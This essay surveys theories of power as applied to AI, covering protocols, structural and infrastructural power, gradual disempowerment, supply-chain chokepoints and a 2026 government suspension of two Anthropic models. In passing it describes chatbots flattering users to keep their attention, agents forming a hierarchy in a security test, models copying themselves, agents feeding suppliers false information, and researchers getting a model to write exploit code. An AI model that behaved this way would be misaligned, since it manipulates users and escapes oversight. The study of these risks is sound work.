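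Lukes would probably call this power only if somebody could have done something about it, while Hayward would call it power regardless. They could agree more easily about a standard that someone owns. Grewal points out that the people who control Microsoft's software gained a lot of power over daily life without anyone voting for them. This is agential power, although it came from millions of separate choices.

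His remedy is collective politics. For example, Hebrew became an everyday language again because people decided together to learn it, and no individual could have revived it alone. Governments can use the law against a dominant standard at home, but this is much harder across borders, where there is no common government.

Grewal explains why people adopt a standard, while the media theorist Alexander Galloway is more interested in how it affects them afterwards. In *Galloway on Protocol*, an extract from a 2004 book, he argues that the internet is controlled through *protocols*, the technical rules by which computers exchange data. He rejects the common view that the internet is beyond control because it has no centre. He compares protocols to the rules of the road, which let drivers choose their own routes but require all of them to stop at red lights.

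Galloway thinks protocols both spread control out and concentrate it. The rules for sending data let any two computers on the internet communicate directly, but the system that turns website names into numerical addresses is a strict hierarchy with a single root.

Protocols still need people to run them, however. *The myth of the decentralised internet* examines the protocol that joins separate networks into one internet, and argues that institutions and working practices matter as much as the technology. "Control without a centre" is therefore a fair description of how data moves, but it is misleading about who maintains and changes the rules.

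### Whether chatbots seek power

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in *Thesis Eleven*, applies these theories to AI. It takes the term "power-seeking" from the literature on existential risk and uses it to describe ordinary chatbots. Latour listed things that objects do, such as allowing, encouraging and blocking, and the article adds seeking power. It defines something as power-seeking if it tends to extend its activities in ways that would increase its ability to act or its control over others. This requires no planning, unlike the power-seeking that worries Carlsmith.

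The article argues that chatbots depend on ever more data and computing power. They keep people's attention by sounding human, flattering them and remembering earlier conversations, and the conversations supply new data. It cites American research in which users considered flattering chatbots more moral and trustworthy than less flattering ones, and were less likely to apologise for bad behaviour after talking to them. Promises about future versions attract the investment for more data centres. The doubts it raises about whether language models can solve open mathematical problems are out of date, but the argument about chatbots doesn't rely on them.

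The process is plausible, but it is less clear that the chatbot itself seeks power. A company that designs a product to hold people's attention is seeking power in the ordinary sense, and attributing this to the product could distract from the company. The article also describes missiles and submarines as seeking power, which suggests that its definition is too broad. Its questions seem more useful than its definition, because they direct attention to the people, buildings and predictions that allow a technology to spread.

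Mühlhoff (2020) argues in *Human-Aided Artificial Intelligence* that systems based on deep learning capture human intelligence instead of simulating it. People supply that intelligence when they label pictures or solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. On this view, the system is a hybrid of people and machines, so it would be a mistake to treat the program as an agent separate from its users.

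*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and proposes recognising AI as a "fourth societal actor". It agrees that AI's capacity to act depends on its relations with other things, and it doesn't claim that AI is a legal person or a moral agent. But it requires an actor to be a unified system to which people can attribute actions, so it excludes markets. One of the hospital's purchasing agents might meet that test.

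The better description probably depends on what needs to change. If the problem is very low pay for people who label data, Mühlhoff's description includes those workers, while a description of AI as a separate actor may leave them out. If an agent keeps sending suppliers false information, someone needs to be able to single out that agent.

### Decoys

*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) uses Castells's theory to study the AI industry. It argues that a network of companies, investors and politicians is gaining lasting control over money, data, labour and equipment, and that most criticism of AI misses this. Critics instead pursue *decoys*, debates that seem to hold the industry to account but help it grow. The five decoys are debates about what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate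 it.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI developers. Established companies can gain from rules they help to write, especially if newcomers find the rules harder to meet. Vertesi and colleagues criticize the EU's AI Act because it regulates the technology and often leaves companies to assess their own risks. They see more promise in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates how dominant companies deal with others.

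They also warn of *shape-shifting*. When regulators target one part of a network, companies can move the work elsewhere, for instance by sending data processing to a country with weaker rules. Even a chief executive may be the wrong target if the board and investors set the company's direction.

Almost any criticism of AI could count as a decoy under this theory, and if both supporters and critics help the industry grow, it is hard to say what would be evidence against the theory. A topic can also be important even if it is convenient for companies. The OpenAI agents that formed a hierarchy during a security test were a real safety problem, whoever benefits from talk about safety. But shape-shifting is still a good reason to doubt any plan that relies on watching a single part of a network.

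### Whether anyone answers for a network

One objection to accounts of distributed power is that if control belongs to a whole network, nobody can be held accountable for what it does. A company whose software had seriously harmed someone could blame a network of users, suppliers, data and machines. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists "actor network dynamics" among the conditions that prevent accountability for AI. When many teams and levels of an organisation share responsibility, it can become so diluted that no single team or level has to answer for the outcome. People may also blame one another or the AI.

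*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) supports the objection with a proof that, in a formal model of people and AI agents working together, accountability breaks down once the agents' autonomy passes a calculable threshold. In a simplified case with AI agents and doctors, the outcome depends on how autonomous each agent is and how the agents and doctors interact. A hospital can change both, so it could aim to stay below the threshold.

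Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, separates action from accountability. In an example borrowed from Latour, a gun and the person holding it change each other, so neither acts alone. Singhal argues that the whole network acts, but only people and institutions can be held accountable for what it does. How accountable each is depends on their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

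Singhal points out that a model said to have "gone rogue" has crossed a line that people drew. The model's judgment comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. Descriptions of failure often leave out the people involved. For example, OpenAI's safety framework treats a model's ability to copy itself as a concern whether the model acts on its own initiative or on instructions, so the description omits the person who gave the instructions.

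Singhal grants that training transforms the judgments that go into a model and can produce behaviour that nobody expected. This limits what tracing can achieve. If tracing a failure leads to thousands of people who each ranked a few answers, none of them could have done much to prevent it. It is more useful to find whoever wrote the ranking guidelines, because that person can change them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar test for the law. In its hypothetical example, a household's AI agents improve the home internet connection by using nearby networks, one of which belongs to a defence contractor. The agents consult other AI services in the process, and no one in the house knows what they are doing. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law must connect what each AI system does to the people most able to control it, who may not be the people who own the router.

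When a network causes an outcome, the people in it can still be responsible. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses actor-network theory to argue that when AI agents cause harm by interacting, the whole network produces that harm, not simply the programmers' intentions. An investigator can accept this claim about causes and still ask who could have acted differently.

The reply to the objection is convincing where each link belongs to someone with the authority to change it, but much weaker for a standard that nobody owns. An investigator who asked why the whole market expects a reply within the hour might find hundreds of buyers who had each sensibly copied the others. Tracing the links would usefully show that no one could change the rule, but somebody would still have to create a body that could.

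### Overseeing the links

Suppose the hospital group traces the missing glove orders through its own systems. The investigators find that the agents wrote their lines about slow replies separately but took the reply times from one shared record, which counts every hour of the day and night. A message that arrives at six in the evening and is answered at nine the next morning is recorded as a 15-hour delay. But the glove maker opens at eight, so it took only one working hour to reply.

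A technician could change the record to count working hours, and the correction would reach all 40 agents. Somebody would also have to delete the lines the agents had already written. If oversight means supervising decisions, this fault is easy to miss, because nobody made a bad decision about the glove maker.

On the distributed view, oversight means knowing which links matter and being able to change them. The hospital group would need a map of the records, programs and companies that its agents rely on, and a named person with the authority to change each link or demand a change. The group could also require its agents to send a short reason whenever they stop buying from a firm. This requirement would be a protocol in Galloway's sense. It would create a record that the order book does not provide, although the stated reasons might be false.

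Tracing is slow, though. If each investigation took two working days, a manager who did nothing else could complete about ten a month, while the agents placed 2,000 orders a day. Supplier complaints and the nurses' hidden boxes would probably be better starting points than a random sample of orders. The map would also go out of date as the agents changed their tools and instructions.

A good map wouldn't give the hospital group any authority over other buyers either. The technician can correct the group's own record but has no say in how the rest of the market counts hours. To change the market's counting method, the glove maker would have to join with other small suppliers and press the buyers, or a government, to adopt a different rule.

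## Structural power, in which social arrangements shape outcomes without a commander

A glove maker that has to answer every buyer within the hour may end up paying someone to watch a screen all night. No single buyer could release the firm from this rule, because the others would still expect an answer. *Structural power* can mean the power of such an arrangement or, as Abizadeh points out, somebody's power over it, and people arguing about AI often switch from one meaning to the other.

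### Two meanings of structural power

Lazar, drawing on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, describes a social structure as roughly a network of roles, relationships, incentives, norms and widely shared attitudes. The people in the roles can change while the pattern of outcomes stays much the same. Haslanger discusses a couple who are equally able and have no prejudices about who should look after children. They can't afford childcare, and women where they live earn less than men. When they have a baby, the sensible choice is for the woman to give up her job. Her character doesn't explain this, since another woman in her position would probably do the same.

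In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political theorist Iris Marion Young imagines a single mother, Sandy, who has to move because a developer has bought her building. She finds a flat she can barely afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, and she has spent her savings on a car to get to work. She and her two children may become homeless, although everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently.

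Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) explains that a state or company with what the political economist Susan Strange called "structural power" doesn't need to win particular disputes, because it sets the terms on which everyone else deals. For example, a government that decides which kinds of loan are legal limits what banks can offer before any borrower applies. Herrera applies the idea to countries such as Spain and Chile, which may use AI widely while others control the money, equipment and standards behind it.

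The one-hour rule could be structural in either sense, and the night shift would be equally long in both cases. If hundreds of buyers adopted the rule by copying one another, it resembles the housing market that traps Sandy. If an association of hospitals wrote it into a standard contract, the association has power in Strange's sense, and the glove maker can complain to it.

### Whether a structure can have power over anyone

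Lazar accepts that people can sensibly use "power" for what structures do, and that we would call some of their effects power if a person had decided on them. But he prefers to keep the word for a relation between agents, and holds that "all power is ultimately exercised by agents". He argues that other concepts, such as the fair distribution of opportunities, can describe how structures affect people's prospects, but no other concept describes one agent's ability to control another. Structures still matter a great deal on this view because they often determine who has power over whom. He gives the example of law and policing in the United States, which give white Americans power over black Americans.

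The best reply is to question whether the language of distribution covers everything left over. Young argued in 1990 that treating justice as a matter of who gets what hides questions about who decides and what people are able to do. A theory of distribution can describe the glove maker's lost sales, but the glove maker has also changed its working hours, against its wishes, to suit other people. That is very close to Dahl's idea of power over someone, except that nobody is in A's position.

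Lazar could answer that the buyers together are A, since he allows an unorganised aggregate to have power. But then "exercised by agents" means only that people's actions keep the structure going, which Young and Haslanger would accept. The reply shows that structures can direct people's conduct as well as their share of goods. Whether to call this "power" is partly a choice about words, and Lazar's choice has the advantage of requiring anyone who says "power" to name who holds it.

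Refusing to use the word would be a mistake if it led people to think that nobody had to do anything. Young argues that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, even if none of them is to blame. Those with more power or more to gain from the structure have to do more, so a large hospital group would owe the glove maker a greater effort than a village clinic would. This is hard to put into practice because hundreds of buyers can each accept a share of the responsibility and wait for somebody else to begin.

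### Systems that are both structure and agent

In *Lecture I* (2024), on what he calls the Algorithmic City, Lazar describes *algorithmic intermediaries*, which combine the two forms of power. An algorithmic intermediary is software through which people deal with one another, such as a search engine, a dating app or an online marketplace.

Go-betweens have always had power. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago destroys a marriage by managing what Othello hears about his wife. Iago watches his victim and adapts, so his power is agential, but he can only manipulate a few people at once. Language and law also mediate between people and shape what they can say or do to one another. They reach everybody, but they usually change slowly, and nobody controls a language.

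An algorithmic intermediary can reach billions of people and still adapt to each of them. Its owner can also change it quickly. Lazar mentions Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's news feed to reduce the spread of divisive political material, and BlackRock's investment software Aladdin, which manages $22 trillion of assets.

Critics of structural power have often struggled to explain who is responsible for changing a structure, or how they should do it. With a marketplace that ranks sellers, the answer is fairly obvious, because a company runs the ranking and can alter it. But Lazar notes that the social effects of such systems are often unintended. The company could change its ranking within days, but it couldn't so easily undo the habits that sellers had formed over ten years of trying to rank well under the old one.

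The hospital's purchasing agents are intermediaries between the wards and the suppliers. Within a day, an update to their shared model could make all of them tolerate slower replies, but suppliers that had hired night staff would probably keep those staff in case another buyer's agents were less tolerant.

Lazar also thinks that people lose what he calls *collective self-determination* when they live under social structures that don't reflect their values. In practice, then, he is closer to Hayward than his definition of power suggests. Both would want people to be able to change the one-hour rule, whoever made it.

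### Gradual disempowerment in six claims

The idea that power can ebb away with nobody taking it has become a theory of how AI might end in catastrophe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever sought power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
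2. People keep these systems on course partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces much of that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may be better than people at collecting the rewards.
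5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules, which make it richer.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the idea that being needed protects people. Governments need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. They also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which rely less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. AI could put many more governments in that position, and could also do much of the policing.

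Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending provide $80 of every $100 a government raises. A general strike that halves this income costs it $40. If AI companies later provide most of its revenue, and people only $10 of every $100, the same strike costs it $5. People can still vote, but the government has much less reason to fear them between elections.

The argument about culture is similar. Harmful ideas have always spread, but a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what circulates, a belief could do people great harm and still keep spreading.

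Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence, which is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence over the states they live in, although their art and traditions are in some ways thriving. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses can pay more for land and energy.

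Lazar's objection does little to weaken this theory, because the theory mainly describes people losing power-to. A village can lose the ability to make its own cloth when its last weaver dies, without anyone gaining power over the village.

Somebody would presumably still own the machines, however. If the owners kept control of them, power would be concentrated in a few hands. That would be a serious problem but a more familiar one, because the people holding power could be named and resisted. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership protects people less than it seems to in times of rapid growth. English landowners were in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were people too, though, so the example doesn't show that human owners as a whole could lose out. This is probably the least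 complete part of the theory.

### Why obedient systems would not be enough

AI developers try to *align* each system, so that it does what its designers or users intend. Suppose they succeed completely. A manufacturer asks its AI to cut costs, and the AI replaces most of the staff. A trade association asks another system to argue for lower taxes on automation, and it writes persuasive arguments. A finance ministry asks a third to protect its revenue, and the system advises it to look after the AI companies that now pay most of the tax. Each system has done what its user wanted, and the manufacturer's former workers have less influence over all three organisations.

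A well-meaning manager can't easily stop this. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and competing states to face similar pressure. Aligning a single system wouldn't remove that pressure.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post from February 2025, Jan Kulveit argues that powerful companies and governments, not individuals at home, will probably build and run the most capable AI, so it will be aligned to them. If their reasons for looking after people are weakening, an AI that serves them faithfully won't protect anyone else.

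*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to aligned AI might be very good for us, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a better decision-maker could give them more effective control of their situation. That could well be true of an AI system that served the public and could be dismissed by it, but the argument is less reassuring if the system served a ministry that no longer needed the public. The post also suggests dealing with these problems as they appear. This would work if people noticed the problems while they still had enough influence to fix them, but whether they would is what is in dispute.

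### What figures on pay can show

The share of an economy's output that goes to people as pay is one rough sign of how much the economy depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US gross domestic product has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. They suggest tracking it alongside newer measures, such as how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

Some figures count only employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. The 60 per cent figure also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

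A fall in either measure wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because labour's share also falls when companies raise prices without raising wages or when landlords raise rents.

Workers can earn more even as their share of output falls. If output rises from 100 to 120 and pay rises from 60 to 66, workers earn 10 per cent more while their share drops from 60 to 55 per cent. Both relative disempowerment and an ordinary investment boom would look like this at first. Telling them apart would take many more years of figures, along with evidence about what AI was doing in particular jobs.

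### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues includes only self-reinforcing feedback, such as AI profits paying for lobbying that leads to more AI profits. Societies also have feedback that counteracts change. Job losses can lead to strikes and protest votes, which can lead to rules that slow automation.

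Jedlička also complains that the scenario contains hardly any conflict or organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and American screenwriters have demanded protective rules through their union. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He expects outcomes to differ between countries, so disempowerment in one might not spread to the rest.

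His term *social singularity* refers to an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. The upheaval could come before the AI does and even prevent the AI from arriving. A warning about gradual disempowerment might therefore help prevent the disempowerment it predicts.

The complaint about feedback is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and cultures could correct one another. They argue that a correction may only move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people won't starve, but they will depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The complaint about conflict is more accurate, because the paper mentions strikes and boycotts only briefly and treats protest mainly as something that AI-equipped security forces could predict and shut down.

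Kulveit and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply to Jedlička. Kulveit's earlier post answers a related objection, which he calls a shell game. People who worry about the economy assume that the state will step in, those who worry about the state assume that democratic culture will, and those who worry about culture hope for an economic or political solution. He argues that each answer is reasonable alone, but that all three institutions are coming to need people less at the same time. This is a good point about institutions, though it barely addresses the possibility that millions of angry people might organise against all of them.

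A stronger answer follows from the theory's own premises. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them, but the weavers who smashed looms had less because the looms could replace them. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. On this view, resistance works only if it starts while people are still needed, so its timing matters more than its size.

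*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason why resistance might start too late or never. Culture shapes what people want, so an AI-driven change in culture may feel to them like a change in taste rather than a loss. Someone who has come to prefer an AI companion to the neighbours is unlikely to protest against it. This could happen, but the theory is hard to test, because even contentment can count as evidence for it. The protests that Jedlička lists are at least some evidence that many people still notice what they stand to lose.

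Usefulness may also not be the only thing that protects people. In the comments on *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one reader asks why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another replies that people who work care about those who don't, many of whom are their relatives. But the workers who support pensioners are themselves useful, and can insist that pensions are paid. It is an open question whether anyone could insist on behalf of a whole population that was no longer needed.

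Jedlička accepts that some paths may lead to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, and that a long quiet decline could come before a sudden revolt. They therefore disagree mostly about how likely a decline is to continue uninterrupted, which neither side has a way to measure.

### When lost influence counts as permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they describe "effectively irreversible", a much stronger claim than that people will come to depend on AI. For it to be true, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, humanity must have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic means of restoring it, then or later. Dependence isn't enough, and neither is delegation that people can take back. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every action, but they need to be able to challenge decisions and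 change the arrangements.

Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to keep present weakness apart from permanent loss. H, between 0 and 1, stands for how much influence people have at a given time. Q is the probability that they will keep their influence or get it back, given that some hazardous process is under way. The probability of permanent loss is then:

P(permanent loss) = 1 − Q

Neither quantity has an agreed scale, but invented numbers show why both are useful. In a country under foreign occupation, people have little say, so H might be 0.1, but they remember how to govern themselves and have allies abroad, so Q might be 0.9. A comfortable society that has handed most of its administration to AI might have an H of 0.6 and a Q of 0.3. The occupied country has the lower H, but its risk of permanent loss is 10 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the comfortable society.

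A long-lasting loss may not be permanent, since a country that hasn't recovered in fifty years might recover in the next ten. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why elections, strikes, retraining and help from elsewhere would all keep failing to reverse it.

Kulveit and colleagues offer part of such an explanation. Automated security forces could make revolt hopeless. Firms and students may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so those skills could disappear before AI has fully replaced them. Countries that hold back from AI might become too weak to help the others. These are good reasons to think recovery would get harder, but they don't show that it would be impossible. Jedlička's point about countries going different ways matters here, because one large country that kept its human institutions working could preserve the knowledge that others had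 lost.

Evidence about individuals doesn't settle questions about structural power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes the disempowerment of a person in a particular situation from a more permanent, structural kind. Someone who lets a chatbot write a difficult letter gives up some influence over that letter but can write the next one unaided. The study suggests that competition connects the two kinds. If teams of people and AI produce work that reflects human values less well, but faster, they may drive out people who work without AI.

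### Approving every order

Suppose the hospital group responds to the loss of its glove supplier by hiring the 34 managers it needs to review all 2,000 orders a day. Every order now needs a person's approval before it goes out, so on paper the group has complete control over its agents.

The group also still employs 20 buyers from before it used the agents. Each can place 50 orders a day by telephone, so together they could handle 1,000, or half of what the hospitals need. Because the agents do the work, the group doesn't replace buyers who leave. If four leave every year, the 12 who remain after two years could place 600 orders a day, and after five years no buyers remain.

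The managers still approve orders and can reject a bad one, but they have never had to find a supplier, negotiate a price or arrange a Sunday delivery with a warehouse. Their only alternative to the agents' proposals is an empty storeroom. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar situation for whole countries in 2049, in which AI makes procurement decisions and elected representatives ratify the algorithms' recommendations. That scenario is speculative, but a much less advanced system could put the hospital's managers in the same position.

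When the buyers leave, an informal check on head office also disappears. A buyer who knew that the nurses liked a certain glove might have kept ordering it even after a head-office memo favoured larger suppliers. The group had to tolerate some of this because it needed its buyers. Soldiers who may refuse an order protect a population in a similar way, on a larger scale.

The loss isn't permanent by Sienicki and Sienicki's test as long as the group can train new buyers or hire them from other hospitals. That gets harder if the other hospitals have made the same saving. The suppliers may also have closed their telephone lines because hardly anyone was calling, so even trained buyers could have nobody to ring. A health ministry might still restore the old arrangements by requiring suppliers to accept orders from people, but no single hospital could.

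If power is structural, oversight requires the group to stay able to buy without the agents, as well as to check their decisions. If it runs ten hospitals of equal size, it could have one of them buy without the agents for a day each month. That would mean about 200 orders, which four buyers could place. The directors could also track how many staff can place an order unaided and how long a full changeover would take, since they couldn't learn either from a record of approvals.

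Keeping the 20 buyers at $60,000 each would cost the group $1.2 million a year, and a rival that dismissed its own buyers could spend the savings on new equipment. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a safeguard sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A law requiring every hospital group to keep a team of buyers would remove the rival's advantage, but only within the country that passed it.

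## Infrastructural power, in which control comes from what others depend on

A hospital group that no longer employs buyers can't do without its automated purchasing agents, so any company or government that can cut them off has power over the hospitals. Many writers call this *infrastructural power* because it works through systems that others depend on, such as roads, payment networks or cloud computing. It is easier to locate than the power of a market or a standard because somebody usually owns the system. However, Michael Mann, the sociologist who introduced the term, meant something rather different by it.

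### Two ways for a state to be strong

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. *Despotic power* is the range of actions a state's rulers can take without routine negotiation with the rest of society. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across its territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with anyone, but he had trouble reaching people far away. A modern democratic government can't execute people at will, but it can tax their wages before they receive them.

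The two kinds of power can vary separately, which gives four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, such as ancient Rome | Authoritarian, such as the Soviet Union |

A feudal king governed mostly through infrastructure that nobles, clergy and towns provided and controlled. Mann calls modern democracies "bureaucratic" because a bureaucracy is good at carrying out decisions but doesn't set its own goals. He suspects that authoritarian states lose some of their reach in exchange for despotic power. Neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

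States extended their reach through practical techniques. They divided work among specialised branches and coordinated it from the centre. They used writing to send the same message everywhere and to record who owed what. Coins and standard weights let people trade under the state's guarantee, and better roads, ships and telegraphs carried orders faster.

No state could keep these techniques to itself. Scribes in Mesopotamian temple storehouses developed writing to improve their accounts, but by about 1000 BC traders, village priests and small city-states had taken the lead in using it. States also borrowed techniques from others, as when the Soviet Union adopted methods of accounting and surveillance like those of capitalist firms.

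According to Mann, a state is distinctive because it rules a territory from a centre. General Motors rules the assembly of cars, not the land around Detroit, and it tries to extend that control wherever people want cars. Similarly, a cloud company can't tax a hospital or jail its directors, but its reach extends across borders.

### From reach to dependence

People who say a cloud company has infrastructural power usually mean that its customers need it and that it could refuse to serve them. Mann also discusses dependence, but he uses it to explain how rulers gain independence from society. Every complex society needs somebody to enforce its rules, and those who do so become indispensable, which helps them pursue their own interests.

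The later use of the term therefore combines reach with indispensability, two things Mann kept apart. An organization can have one without the other. A tax office can reach every household in a country even if none of them wants its services, and the only factory that makes some rare chemical may know nothing about the customers who depend on it.

Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* helped shift political theorists' attention from states to technical objects. Its best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses had them built that way to keep out buses, and so keep poor and black New Yorkers who relied on them from reaching the beaches. Historians have since disputed both the motive and the effect. Winner also argued that some technologies need a particular kind of authority, as an atomic bomb needs a strict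 chain of command whoever owns it. It is unclear whether advanced AI likewise needs a few giant suppliers or just happens to have them.

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star stressed that whether something works as infrastructure depends on who is using it. A flight of stairs that most people climb without noticing is a barrier to someone in a wheelchair. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises her view: people whom infrastructure serves well don't see it until it breaks down. Customers may therefore learn how much they depend on a supplier only when they lose it.

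In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how governments exploit such dependence. Global networks often grow around a few hubs because hubs are efficient. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) or cut others off from it (the *chokepoint effect*).

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012, European Union rules made the company disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman argue that a government with a hub on its territory also needs legal authority over the hub and institutions capable of using it.

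A government exercises this power across borders through companies it doesn't own, whereas Mann described a state's power within its own territory. *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026) therefore calls for a re-evaluation of his concept. This power is also narrower than Strange's structural power, because a government can cut somebody off without setting the rules for everybody else.

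### The AI supply chain

An AI agent depends on a long chain of suppliers. One company designs the processors, and another makes them with *lithography* machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The processors need very fast memory beside them. A cloud company installs the processors in data centres, and a model company rents out access to a model that runs there.

The shares below are estimates for the second quarter of 2025 by the research firms TrendForce, Counterpoint and Synergy, and they may have changed since.

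| Layer | How concentrated it is | What a refusal to supply would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia sells most AI processors | Buyers keep their chips but struggle to get more |
| Lithography | ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines | Chipmakers can't expand their most advanced production |
| Fabrication | TSMC has about 70 per cent of contract chipmaking | Deliveries of new chips stop |
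| Memory | SK Hynix has about 60 per cent of high-bandwidth memory, and Micron and Samsung make nearly all the rest | New AI processors go unfinished |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 63 per cent | Systems that run there stop at once |
| Model access | A few companies offer the most capable models | Agents stop at once or move to another model |

The chokepoints with the fewest alternatives are also the slowest to take effect. ASML has no competitor in its most advanced lithography machines, but if it stopped selling them tomorrow, every data centre would keep running. A model company can disable a model within hours, even though it has several competitors. Control over lithography is therefore useful for slowing the construction of more powerful systems, but nearly useless for stopping an agent quickly.

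Market shares also understate dependence. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip. A customer comparing five models can appear to have plenty of choice even if all five rely on one supplier.

Electricity, cooling and cables can be chokepoints too. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes *legal* sovereignty, such as jurisdiction over data, from *operational* sovereignty, the ability to run and adjust the systems. Training a large model is hard to move because it needs thousands of chips working in sync in one place. A country could own a model and still be unable to train the next version if its grid can't supply the power. Cruzes works for a maker of optical network equipment, which may explain the attention to cables, but the distinction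 is still useful.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

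The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called this a grave flaw and wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, while Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

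Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. If so, the order removed very little hacking ability from the world. The Council on Foreign Relations lists other proposed explanations for the order, including Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models and a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access without White House permission.

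Nobody had used export law in this way before. The department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A critic quoted by Gizmodo objected that export rules are not "a roving license to ban unsafe products". Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the model's parameters never leave the company's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

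The department lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press, the department's letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

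Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

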